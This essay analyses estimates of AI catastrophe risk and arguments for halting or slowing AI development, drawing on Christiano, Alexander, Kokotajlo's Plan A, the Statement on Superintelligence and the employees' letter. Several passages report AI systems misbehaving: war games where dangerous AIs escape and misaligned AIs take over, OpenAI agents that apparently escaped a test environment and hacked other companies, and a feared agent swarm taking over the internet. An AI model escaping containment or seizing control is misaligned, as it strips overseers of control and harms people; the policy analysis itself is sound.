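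The arithmetic also assumes that the gambles are independent, and with AI they may not be. Suppose there is an even chance that every release carries a 10% risk and an even chance that none carries any. Each release then looks like a 5% risk to someone who doesn't know which is true. After fourteen releases, the chance of catastrophe is about 39% instead of 51%, because there is a 50% chance that none of the releases was dangerous. Each safe release is also evidence that the danger is low, though only weak evidence if the next model can do things that the last one couldn't.

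Whether AI is a repeated gamble at all matters more. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come from making a change. The nuclear standoff is a state risk, but building the first superintelligence may be a step risk, which people take only once. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues similarly that success promises lasting safety, so nobody would have to take the gamble again.

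That promise holds only if the first safe superintelligence prevents dangerous ones from following. Christiano allowed for the possibility that it doesn't in his 2023 takeover estimate. If several companies reach superintelligence separately, each takes the step.

An estimate of the risk of catastrophe over all future dates already includes the risk from repeated releases. If someone puts the risk without a halt at 20%, that is the total for all releases, and multiplying it by the number of releases would count the same risk more than once. People who judge each model separately, as companies do when they decide on a release, need to account for the repetition.

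Alexander uses the Kelly criterion, a rule from gambling theory, to argue for caution. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet any amount, once a day, on a coin flip that she calls correctly 75% of the time. If she stakes everything every day, after five days she has about $7,600 on average, but a 76% chance of having nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, she would stake half of what she has each day. Alexander thinks that science and technology are excellent bets, and that society has mostly recovered from the losing ones, such as leaded petrol. But developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. If humanity developed ten such technologies, each with a 50% chance of destroying the world, its chance of surviving would be 1 in 1,024.

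Taken strictly, the rule forbids too much. It treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so it rejects any bet that carries that risk, whatever the odds. Alexander accepts that every new technology has some minute chance of destroying the world, so the rule would forbid all of them. Jones's version with γ = 1 uses the same logarithmic curve but allows a 33% risk, because he gives extinction a value of zero instead of minus infinity. A gambler can also keep her money by not betting, but a world that refuses the AI bet still faces the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

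The rule is more useful as advice about how much to stake. Developers can test systems that are too weak to destroy the world, learn from the failures, and stop before building one that could. This would justify a halt at some point whether the estimated probability of catastrophe is 20% or 95%, but it doesn't determine how low that probability should be before anyone continues.

### Asking the people at risk

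Häggström asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström adds that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives depend on his decisions.

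The Manhattan Project is a precedent. Its physicists considered whether the first nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely but had not completely ruled it out, and the project tested the bomb in July 1945 without consulting the rest of the world.

If risking someone's life requires her consent, the size of the risk matters much less. The lack of consent is an objection to a 1% risk as well as to a 95% one, however long people would live if the gamble succeeded. It could therefore justify a halt even for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

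Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard. A patient can refuse a medical treatment, but if every person on Earth could veto large projects, nobody could build anything that affected many people, and the technical progress that made the world rich would have been impossible. Without a veto, though, some people will bear the risk against their will. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

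A halt affects people without their agreement too. Someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured also has a claim to be asked, and a majority that votes for a halt overrides her. Most people would think it worse to kill someone than to let her die of a disease, which favours the halt. But the difference is less clear when a government prevents other people from developing the cure. The need for consent is a good argument against letting companies decide, but a weaker argument for any particular decision.

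Growiec and Prettner suggest that political leaders and the heads of AI companies seem exceptionally willing to accept existential risk, and that competition may push them to accept more. The decision would then reflect the tolerance of these few people rather than the planner's low tolerance.

Very little evidence exists about what risk the public would accept. The surveys of AI researchers did not include a question about what chance of catastrophe would be too high. The organiser of an informal online poll asked effective altruists for the lowest probability of doom that would make developing human-level AI unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people answered. The organiser's own answer was 80%. He counted a bloodless AI takeover as doom even if human welfare then rose rapidly, and he thought a world run by AI might still solve poverty and ageing. One respondent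 found the question monstrous, arguing that any answer above zero amounts to saying how many people one is willing to kill on average. The organiser replied by asking about the billions who might die without AI, and whether a United Nations vote would make a 33% risk acceptable.

The uproar of September 2026 shows how people respond when they first hear the numbers, though it isn't a poll. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views. Many people took Evan Hubinger's reply, with its estimate of over 10%, as either a blunder or marketing by Anthropic, which was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios explained that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can express enormous uncertainty. Much of the public heard it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft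 had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

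## Asking whether a halt can be had, and what to recommend if not

Someone can conclude that the current risk is far too high and that a halt would reduce it, and still not know what to recommend. No individual can order a halt, and no government can simply impose one on its rivals, so the right advice depends on who would act on it.

The world's governments could act together, or one government might have to act while its rivals carry on. A single person can only choose what to work on or campaign for. She can consistently recommend a halt for the world, regulation for her own government and safety research for herself, all based on the same estimate of the risk.

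### Christiano's answers

Paul Christiano separated these questions in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023). Earlier that year he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He thought that if the whole world gave priority to reducing catastrophic risk, it could do so with a "global, long-lasting, and effectively enforced pause" on frontier AI, including a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware. In an ideal world, he thought, the safest course would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared.

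He didn't want that pause to be the only option considered. It would have major downsides, and he thought governments were unlikely to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger.

He found a pause by Western countries alone harder to judge. If chipmakers kept producing, laboratories would come out of the pause with much more hardware and could quickly make up the lost progress. Some development would also move to countries with looser rules during the pause. But he thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be acting at home. They could require better security or better tests before a company trained a larger model, which would often cause a temporary pause while the company met the requirement. They could also limit how fast the computing power used for training grows.

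For companies, he backed responsible scaling policies, in which a company announces in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to stop and which protections it must have before continuing. He guessed that a very good policy, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. In the comments on the post, he explained that he had in mind international regulation of this kind, not voluntary promises. He expected tests to reveal dangerous abilities before they caused a catastrophe, and thought this evidence would make a pause much easier to get.

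Someone can prefer a halt in principle and still recommend something else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 20%, a global halt would remove all of it, and campaigners have a 15% chance of getting one. Campaigning for the halt then lowers the risk by three percentage points on average. Campaigning for a conditional policy that would cut the risk tenfold, to 2%, and has a 30% chance of adoption lowers it by 5.4 points. Each measure removes a fixed share of the risk, so the size of the risk doesn't affect the choice, and the conditional policy would still be better if the risk were 95%.

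A pessimist would probably not accept the tenfold cut. Christiano noted that a more pessimistic person might see a risk of 10% or more even if every developer had a very good policy. He also conceded that people could reasonably object to calling companies "responsible" if they caused a 1% risk of extinction.

One commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* thought the tenfold figure was wild and expected even a strong international treaty to reduce the risk only from about 60% to about 50%, because alignment might be too hard for a few more years to help and because treaties are difficult to enforce. The commenter withdrew that estimate in March 2026. Christiano replied that a world that had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years would put far more effort into safety than the world does now. If alignment still proved too hard, he thought there was perhaps an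 even chance of holding off for many more years, until other technologies or new institutions changed the situation.

Another commenter agreed with Christiano that a single company or country could defensibly continue, but didn't think it sensible for the world as a whole to do so. The commenter saw perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance that better software and further training could overcome the main limitations of the AI agents of 2023. Even that small chance was enough for the commenter to say that "if I personally ran the world", nobody would be building larger systems.

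### What one government can do

The risk of an AI takeover depends on political will. Ryan Greenblatt estimates it at 7% in the best situation for political will and 75% in the worst, so each percentage point of probability that moves from the worst to the best lowers the overall risk by about 0.7 points. Someone who accepts those figures has a strong reason to work for more political will, even if the best situation is unlikely.

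Greenblatt is also one of the six authors listed in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* for AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The plan describes five options for an American president in about 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, goes through them in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

| Plan | What the United States does | How much delay it allows |
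|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race | None |
| C | Regulates them, but only as far as it can while staying ahead of China | A few months |
| B | Does the same, and tries to hold back Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage | As much as it can gain by holding China back |
| A | Agrees with China on slow, monitored progress | About ten years |
| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down | As long as the agreement lasts |

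Under Plan C, China's progress determines the length of the delay. As long as the government insists on staying ahead, the delay would be the same few months whether its adviser put the risk at 20% or 95%. But two advisers with those estimates would probably disagree about whether the government should insist. By falling behind, a country gives up a good chance of a superintelligence that does what it wants if the risk is 20%, but only a one-in-twenty chance if the risk is 95%.

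Staying ahead also matters less if the rival is mostly copying. Kokotajlo thinks much of China's progress comes from imitating American methods, training on the output of American models and, he assumes, spying. On that view, the United States can slow China most effectively by slowing itself. He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing budget to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%.

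Kokotajlo also now thinks the plan should have begun with American regulation and only then moved to negotiations with China. A country that has already made sacrifices at home would be more convincing when it asked a rival to do the same. Starting early would also help if AI moves faster than expected. He sees a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but the scenario's agreement with China comes only in 2029.

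In 2023 Christiano was judging a complete Western pause on large training runs, while Kokotajlo proposes a partial slowdown that leaves companies free to keep selling AI, so their views are not exact opposites. But they would probably disagree about a longer American slowdown. A rival that depends on copying would progress more slowly than it does now, while one with its own ideas and a growing stock of chips would pull ahead. Kokotajlo says he has not worked the proposal out in detail, and he assumes the spying, so his argument is a reason to study how much China copies before relying on it.

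### What one person should campaign for

In the June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks what would happen if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China. He gives a 15% chance that the talks would end in a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most people who work on AI safety. China is behind, so almost anything that buys time helps it, and its leaders have said they worry about AI. But he expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks, and he worries that leaders might not trust the methods for checking compliance.

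He puts the chance of a good agreement at some time before the point of no return at 40%. This is higher than the 15%, even though it allows for the United States never agreeing, because much could change first. He thinks there is a 50% chance that a disaster will frighten the public in time, and a new government might be keener to negotiate. The 15% is therefore the better guide to talks now, and the 40% to a campaign to build support for later talks.

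Alexander doesn't base his case for campaigning on either figure alone. He worries that the strongest forms of pause activism create hostility that makes later cooperation harder, and that activists will focus on attacking alignment researchers and the most careful laboratories. He also fears that they will get a bad pause, which might leave laboratories with a stockpile of unused computing power, hand the lead to countries that don't pause, or calm the public without slowing AI much. He thinks that strengthening some existing pro-pause groups could do net harm, but that more activism from people outside those groups is now probably beneficial. He supports it "nervously but committedly".

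He dislikes the argument over whether safety research or a pause matters more, because a pause gives the research more time to work. He thinks that for an individual, small differences in aptitude outweigh any difference between the two causes, and that most people already know whether they would make a better activist or researcher. People can also switch, as MIRI did when it turned from safety research to campaigning for a halt.

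People who work on something other than a halt can still speak up for one. A commenter on Christiano's post wanted people to say loudly that a global pause would be best, fearing that the public would otherwise take "responsible scaling" to mean that carrying on was as safe as possible. Another commenter objected that movements damage themselves when they make scientists endorse the most extreme policy just because it would solve the problem in theory.

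A third commenter distinguished two reasons for not supporting a pause. Some people think it would be a great policy but is unlikely to happen, while others think governments would carry it out badly and make things worse. The commenter understood campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Soares to object only when people use the first reason to avoid saying that a pause would be best.

The distinction is a good one, because the low odds of a halt are a weak reason not to recommend it. Policymakers are less likely to try for a halt if they never hear that it is the best outcome, so keeping quiet lowers the odds further. Low odds are also a weak reason not to campaign. If a failed campaign did no harm, a 1% chance of cutting a 20% risk to 10% would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point on average, which is about eight million lives if the catastrophe is extinction. Campaigners still have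 to ask whether they could do more good elsewhere. The risk of a bad pause is a more serious objection, because it can turn the expected benefit into a loss.

### When campaigning makes things worse

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe without a halt is 20%. A good halt, which many countries join and which gives researchers time, lowers it to 10%. A botched halt, which stops the most careful laboratories and lets the others overtake them, raises it to 25%. All three figures include the danger from other causes while the halt lasts. Neither halt happens without the campaign.

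If the campaign has a 15% chance of producing a good halt and a 40% chance of producing a botched one, the good halt contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points of safety and the botched one costs 0.40 × 5 = 2 points. The campaign increases the risk by half a point. If the chance of a good halt is also 40%, the good halt contributes four points and the campaign lowers the risk by two. (The 15% and 40% for a good halt are borrowed from Alexander's two estimates, but he gives no figure for a botched one.)

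The campaigner breaks even when a good halt is half as likely as a botched one, since it does twice as much good as the other does harm. In general, with G for the chance of a good halt and H for the chance of a botched one, campaigning lowers the risk if

G × (P0 − risk after a good halt) > H × (risk after a botched halt − P0)

At a P0 of 95%, a botched halt can add at most five points, because the risk can't exceed 100%. If a good halt cuts the risk in half, as it does in the 20% case, it removes 47.5 points. The table shows how much the campaign changes the risk, assuming that a botched halt raises it to 100% for the person at 95%.

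| Chance of a good halt | Chance of a botched halt | Change if P0 is 20% | Change if P0 is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | up 1.5 points | down 0.4 points |
| 15% | 40% | up 0.5 points | down 5.1 points |
| 40% | 40% | down 2 points | down 17 points |

This is one reason why high estimates and support for a halt go together. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% can back a campaign that is about nine times as likely to fail badly as to succeed. Someone at 20% can still support a halt, but she has to believe that governments are reasonably likely to do it properly, with a good halt at least half as likely as a bad one.

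Most of the difference comes from assuming that a good halt halves the risk in both cases. If a good halt took only ten points off the 95% risk, and a botched halt added the full five, the results would be the same as at 20%. But adding five points to 95% would make catastrophe certain, which is an extreme case. At 20%, a botched halt lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 75%, a loss of one-sixteenth. The same proportional loss at 95% would add only about 0.3 points to the risk, and the campaign would then be worthwhile even at the 15% chance.

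The example also treats the campaign as the only possible cause of a halt. If governments might halt AI anyway, campaigners should count only what they change. Suppose the risk is 20%, and a campaign raises the chance of a good halt from 38% to 40% and of a botched one from 30% to 40%. The final odds match the last row of the table, but the campaign has added 0.3 points of risk. So Alexander's 40% isn't enough to show that activism helps, and his remark about who the additional activists are matters more to his conclusion.

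Campaigners can also try to improve a halt that is already coming. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, moving one percentage point of probability from a botched halt to a good one lowers the risk by 0.15 points, while adding a point of probability of a good halt where there would have been no halt lowers it by 0.10. For someone at 95%, the two reductions are nearly equal, at about 0.53 and 0.48. People with moderate estimates therefore have more reason to care about the details of an agreement, and may refuse to support one that people with very high estimates would accept.

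### A plan between a halt and a race

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the least bad plan the group knows of. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal to find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* explains that existing companies keep training models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together. The AIs are available to everyone. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 instead of 2040.

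Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause, but Kokotajlo says the slowdown contains two literal pauses. In 2029, development stops for about six months while the countries set up inspections. The second pause is an open-ended halt at a chosen level of capability, that of the best human experts. It begins when developers reach the limits of what they can control, and it lasts until researchers solve alignment. Alexander puts it in the mid-2030s, while Kokotajlo's interview puts it in the late 2030s.

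Its options include Plan S, the full shutdown, but it favors Plan A for several reasons, most of which concern how long an agreement could last. Arms-control agreements tend to end. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades but broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. If a shutdown ends the same way, companies resume at full speed, and the world may have used the time badly.

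Cheating is another reason not to stop completely. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The two governments can stay ahead of a hidden project by adjusting the pace of their open ones, but if the open projects stop completely, the hidden one eventually overtakes them. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may one day need only a university's computers, and inspectors could not find all of those. The authors also don't want to give up what AI at the level of human experts could do for medicine and the economy.

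These reasons count against a long halt whatever the estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 95% has as much to fear from secret projects as someone who puts it at 20%. She can reject the reasons only by disputing the forecasts behind them, for example by arguing that a treaty could last for decades or that the secret project would take much longer.

A slowdown can also be botched. In the scenario, companies go on building data centres during the agreement. Kokotajlo says that if they were a year from superintelligence in 2029 and the deal collapsed in 2033, they might then be only a month away because they would have so much more computing power. He and his co-authors therefore want each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Alternatively, the United States could build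 in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could seize the buildings without attacking a homeland.

Kokotajlo thinks that with these safeguards, a broken deal would leave the world no worse off than if it had made none. In the worked example, a botched halt would then do no harm, so any chance of success would justify trying. But he doesn't consider a broken deal the most likely failure. He is more worried that regulators will wrongly approve a dangerous AI, especially in the early years, and the power to destroy data centres doesn't help if nobody sees a reason to use it. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, would rather limit the building of new data centres and let the software improve. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but answers that governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy chips.

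Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast that the group writes its recommendations as a detailed scenario because many plans prove unworkable once someone thinks through how to carry them out. He calls this test "scenario scrutiny". The group also runs war games in which people act out how governments, companies and AIs would respond. Across about 100 games, players representing the United States and China quite often agreed on a global shutdown, but usually after a dangerous AI had already escaped. About ten games began with both countries wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. Even so, in roughly two of them the players only restricted computing power and didn't let outside scientists see the research. They made little progress on alignment, a new American administration ended the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over.

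The games help find ways a plan might fail, but they are poor evidence of how likely each failure is, because the group designed them and the players know that AI takeover is the subject. The group puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Suppose the risk without the plan is 60%, though he says only that he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on us under present conditions. Adopting the plan would then cut the risk by 45 percentage points. Given a 5% to 20% chance of adoption, the expected reduction would be about two to nine points.

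According to Axios, the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, believes that people can slow superintelligence down but can't stave it off. Some readers of the plan want to try to stop it. One, who puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the leading companies continue as they have, wants a ban on new models. Until that is possible, the reader would stop researchers from sharing discoveries, almost the reverse of Plan A's demand that they publish everything. The reader thinks any delay gives humanity more time for "some miracle". A co-author of Plan A, replying for the project, called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

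Another reader asked why human intelligence enhancement had been left out as a possible way to use the extra decades of a shutdown. The reader argued that a much smarter population might find ways to solve alignment or delay superintelligence for longer. The author who replied thought a whole population was very unlikely to gain that much intelligence even within 60 years, and worried that a few enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

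Kokotajlo has said he might advocate something much closer to a shutdown if he became convinced that countries could make stable agreements lasting decades. He also said he would want something faster if a ten-year slowdown turned out to require simply trusting the Chinese government.

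## Checking the result against people with moderate estimates

Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10–20%. In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely and the public supports it. His example refutes the claim that only people who are nearly certain of catastrophe call for a halt. It is harder to say how common his position is, and why other people with similar estimates won't sign.

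The table gives the latest estimates of seven well-known people. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed without giving a number of their own.

| Who | Latest estimate | Event | Date | Signed or recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction in the coming decades | October 2026 | signed the prohibition |
| Bengio | no single figure | catastrophe from superhuman AI | 2023–2024 | signed the prohibition |
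| Russell | none of his own; cites developers' "significant chance" | human extinction | October 2025 | signed the prohibition |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | did not sign the prohibition; wants a slowdown |
| Musk | up to 20% | AI catastrophe | reported September 2026 | signed the 2023 pause letter; backs Amodei's call for a slowdown |
| Christiano | about 50% | AI takeover, if laboratories build as fast as they can | November 2026 | in 2023, called a global pause the safest course in an ideal world |
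| Turner | about one in three | extinction or a derailment of civilisation | 2026 | wants to slow the largest training runs |

Hinton has given the same range, 10–20%, for different events. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, it is the chance that AI will take over. In *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, it is the chance of extinction. Paul Christiano's 50% is his estimate of the risk without a halt, since he assumes that nobody holds the laboratories back. Two months earlier he had given 15% for a catastrophic loss of control within three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Christiano's two figures cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so they don't show that he changed his mind.

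### Why Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed

The press release for the Statement on Superintelligence quotes Bengio and Russell but not Hinton, so his reasoning has to come from his interviews. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's 10–20% estimate had no basis in science. Hinton replied that he was only trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not making a prediction. He said people wouldn't get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He also pointed out that humanity would get no second chance if AI took over.

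He doesn't claim that the number is accurate. He told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). His argument needs only a substantial risk, so it would be much the same at 5% or 30%. But the car comparison, like Nate Soares's bridge comparison, leaves out the other dangers that the world would still face if it halted AI.

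The Hungarian news site 444 reports in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) that Hinton says he isn't a "doomer" and thinks AI could bring a bright future, though humanity may turn out to have been better off without it. He also expects a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, such as a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, possibly by the end of 2027. He thinks people would recover from it and that it would bring most world leaders to their senses. In IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he recommends building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, so a prohibition would complement his proposal by giving researchers time to work on it.

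When he signed, Bengio, a Montreal professor and the world's most cited AI scientist, said that scientists must first work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people" and that the public should have a much stronger say. He had made a longer argument about risk in a 2023 FAQ on catastrophic AI risks, where he splits the danger into four probabilities, all of which assume that no relevant regulation is introduced.

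- PA is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the chance that someone then instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- PC is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- PD is the chance that existing defences protect humanity anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then

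PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

Bengio lets readers choose their own probabilities. If someone puts PA at 50%, PB and PC at 30% each, and PD at 60%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.4, or about 10%. For the risk to reach 90%, all three factors would have to be at least 90%, which requires confidence about every step. Someone can reach a moderate estimate just by thinking that each step could well happen.

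The formula also suggests that restricting access could reduce the risk without a halt. Bengio notes that if 1,000 times fewer people had access to such AI, the risk would fall by almost as much. In the example, the risk would fall from 10% to about 0.014% if everyone with access were equally likely to cause a disaster. That reduction disappears if the few who keep access are the ones most likely to lose control of the AI, as a leading laboratory might be. In the FAQ he wanted international organisations to develop the most powerful systems, under strict procedures like those for nuclear material.

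He argues that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the harm could be so large. He goes further in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), where he writes that people may disagree about the probability of extinction, but they should make sure it is "infinitesimal" and demand very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He would rather slow down and find the cure for cancer a bit later than double life expectancy quickly at the risk of killing everyone.

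The size of the harm is not enough to support this argument, since a long halt has its own dangers. Bengio's conclusion holds because he compares launching now with launching more safely later. On that comparison, a 10% risk can be enough to justify waiting, provided that the wait is short and researchers use it well.

Russell's argument can use the developers' estimates of the risk instead of his own. He said that the statement calls for adequate safety measures for a technology that, "according to its developers", has a significant chance of causing human extinction, and added, "Is that too much to ask?" He thinks that people who say the technology they are building might kill everyone should have to show that it won't. Someone who considers the developers' figures exaggerated could still accept this, since a company whose technology posed little risk should find it easier to show that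 it is safe.

### What a signature commits to

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% can accept the Statement on Superintelligence if the prohibition doesn't last too long. Suppose scientists would agree that superintelligence is safe once the risk is down to 1%. At the background risk implied by Scott Alexander's figures, this person should accept a prohibition that reduces the risk to that level within about 18 years. After about 20 years, even perfectly safe AI wouldn't make up for the other dangers faced during the delay. The statement sets no time limit, so a moderate who signs it is trusting that its conditions can be met in reasonable time, or that governments would revise them.

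It also leaves open what counts as superintelligence. The letter's context paragraph, quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, by Hardin, uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks", a much lower bar.

The statement also doesn't specify which work must stop now, so people who sign it can disagree about whether it applies to anything happening today. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports it, takes it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence into existence under anything like present conditions. On his reading, companies could keep building ordinary AI. He notes that the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a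 reasonable version of the policy would barely affect AI development in that time. For someone who thinks companies are about to automate AI research, the policy would rule out much more.

Dean Ball, who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, objected to this vagueness. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition that it be proven safe worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. A reader of Mowshowitz's post thought the text was too weak, arguing that the prohibition should start earlier because an AI at human level needs only more hardware to become superhuman.

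The Future of Life Institute organised the statement. Its president, Max Tegmark, answered that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo signed the statement and called it common sense but "not an actual detailed policy proposal". His later Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, is consistent with his signature if the two conditions are met by then.

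Tegmark is less careful about the public's views. The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. He summarised this as 95% not wanting a race to superintelligence. But people who don't support the status quo may want other rules or have no opinion, so the 64% is the better figure.

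The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, by contrast, committed its signatories to so little that people with opposite plans could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The three scientists later signed the call for a prohibition, while the three executives went on building more capable AI.

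### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thinks the 2025 statement exposed a split in the AI safety community that the 2023 one had hidden. He describes two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is coming anyway, because of competition, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

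The estimates in the table don't separate people who want a halt from people who don't. Hinton, at 10–20%, wants a prohibition, and Amodei, at 25%, doesn't. They are estimating different events, so the figures don't show that Amodei is more worried. But a rule that sorted people by their estimates would not put Hinton among those who want a halt and Amodei among those who don't.

Their views about racing separate them better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues against a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. That is very close to Tegmark's description of Camp A, though Amodei says his strategy is to show that careful development is possible and push competitors to copy it, rather than to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

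Tegmark is wrong about which policies the two camps prefer, at least in Amodei's case. He expects Camp A to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B to prefer binding standards, like those for medicines. Yet Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself. Other people don't fit either camp. Alexander, for example, supports campaigns for a pause but also helped write Plan A, which ends in superintelligence.

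Tegmark's division also started an argument about effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. One critic placed most of its money and influence in Camp A. Another member responded with a poll of 39 people on the movement's forum. Of these, 13% never wanted human-level AI, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and 21% wanted one if a particular event or threshold was reached. A further 31% preferred other regulation, and only 5% wanted a safe American laboratory to speed up. The critic answered that the respondents included no large donors. Both could be right, and a poll of 39 volunteers is weak evidence about the whole movement. But the poll does show that two camps leave out people like the 21%, who would oppose a halt today and support one later.

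Tegmark thinks company money doesn't fully explain the division either. An employee of one leading company told him that he would sign the statement if he didn't fear it would hurt his career. Tegmark has since invited such people to sign on the condition that five or ten colleagues also sign.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it with 1,224 signatures, and the count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and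 Meta* that they want the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

They gave two main reasons. The companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control. And each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies.

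The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Ball, who had attacked the 2025 statement, signed this letter but said he doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be needed. Another OpenAI employee who signed wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping".

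Even someone with a low estimate has reason to sign, because preparing the tools takes few resources and nobody has to use them. Moderates have an additional reason, because they have more to fear from a botched halt and reliable inspections make a good one more likely. Mowshowitz writes that before the OpenAI incident he would have opposed forcing every laboratory to slow down, partly because the existing tools were poor, but that he already wanted governments to prepare better ones.

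Soares thinks the letter is too soft. The letter opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed", which he calls a strange way to report that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He also doubts that security measures or oversight would help once AI was rapidly improving itself. His first complaint is fair, since the letter never mentions extinction. But Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing about a signatory's p(doom) from their signature.

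### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond the letter and called for a slower pace now. Amodei had become convinced because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had shown what misaligned systems might do together. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

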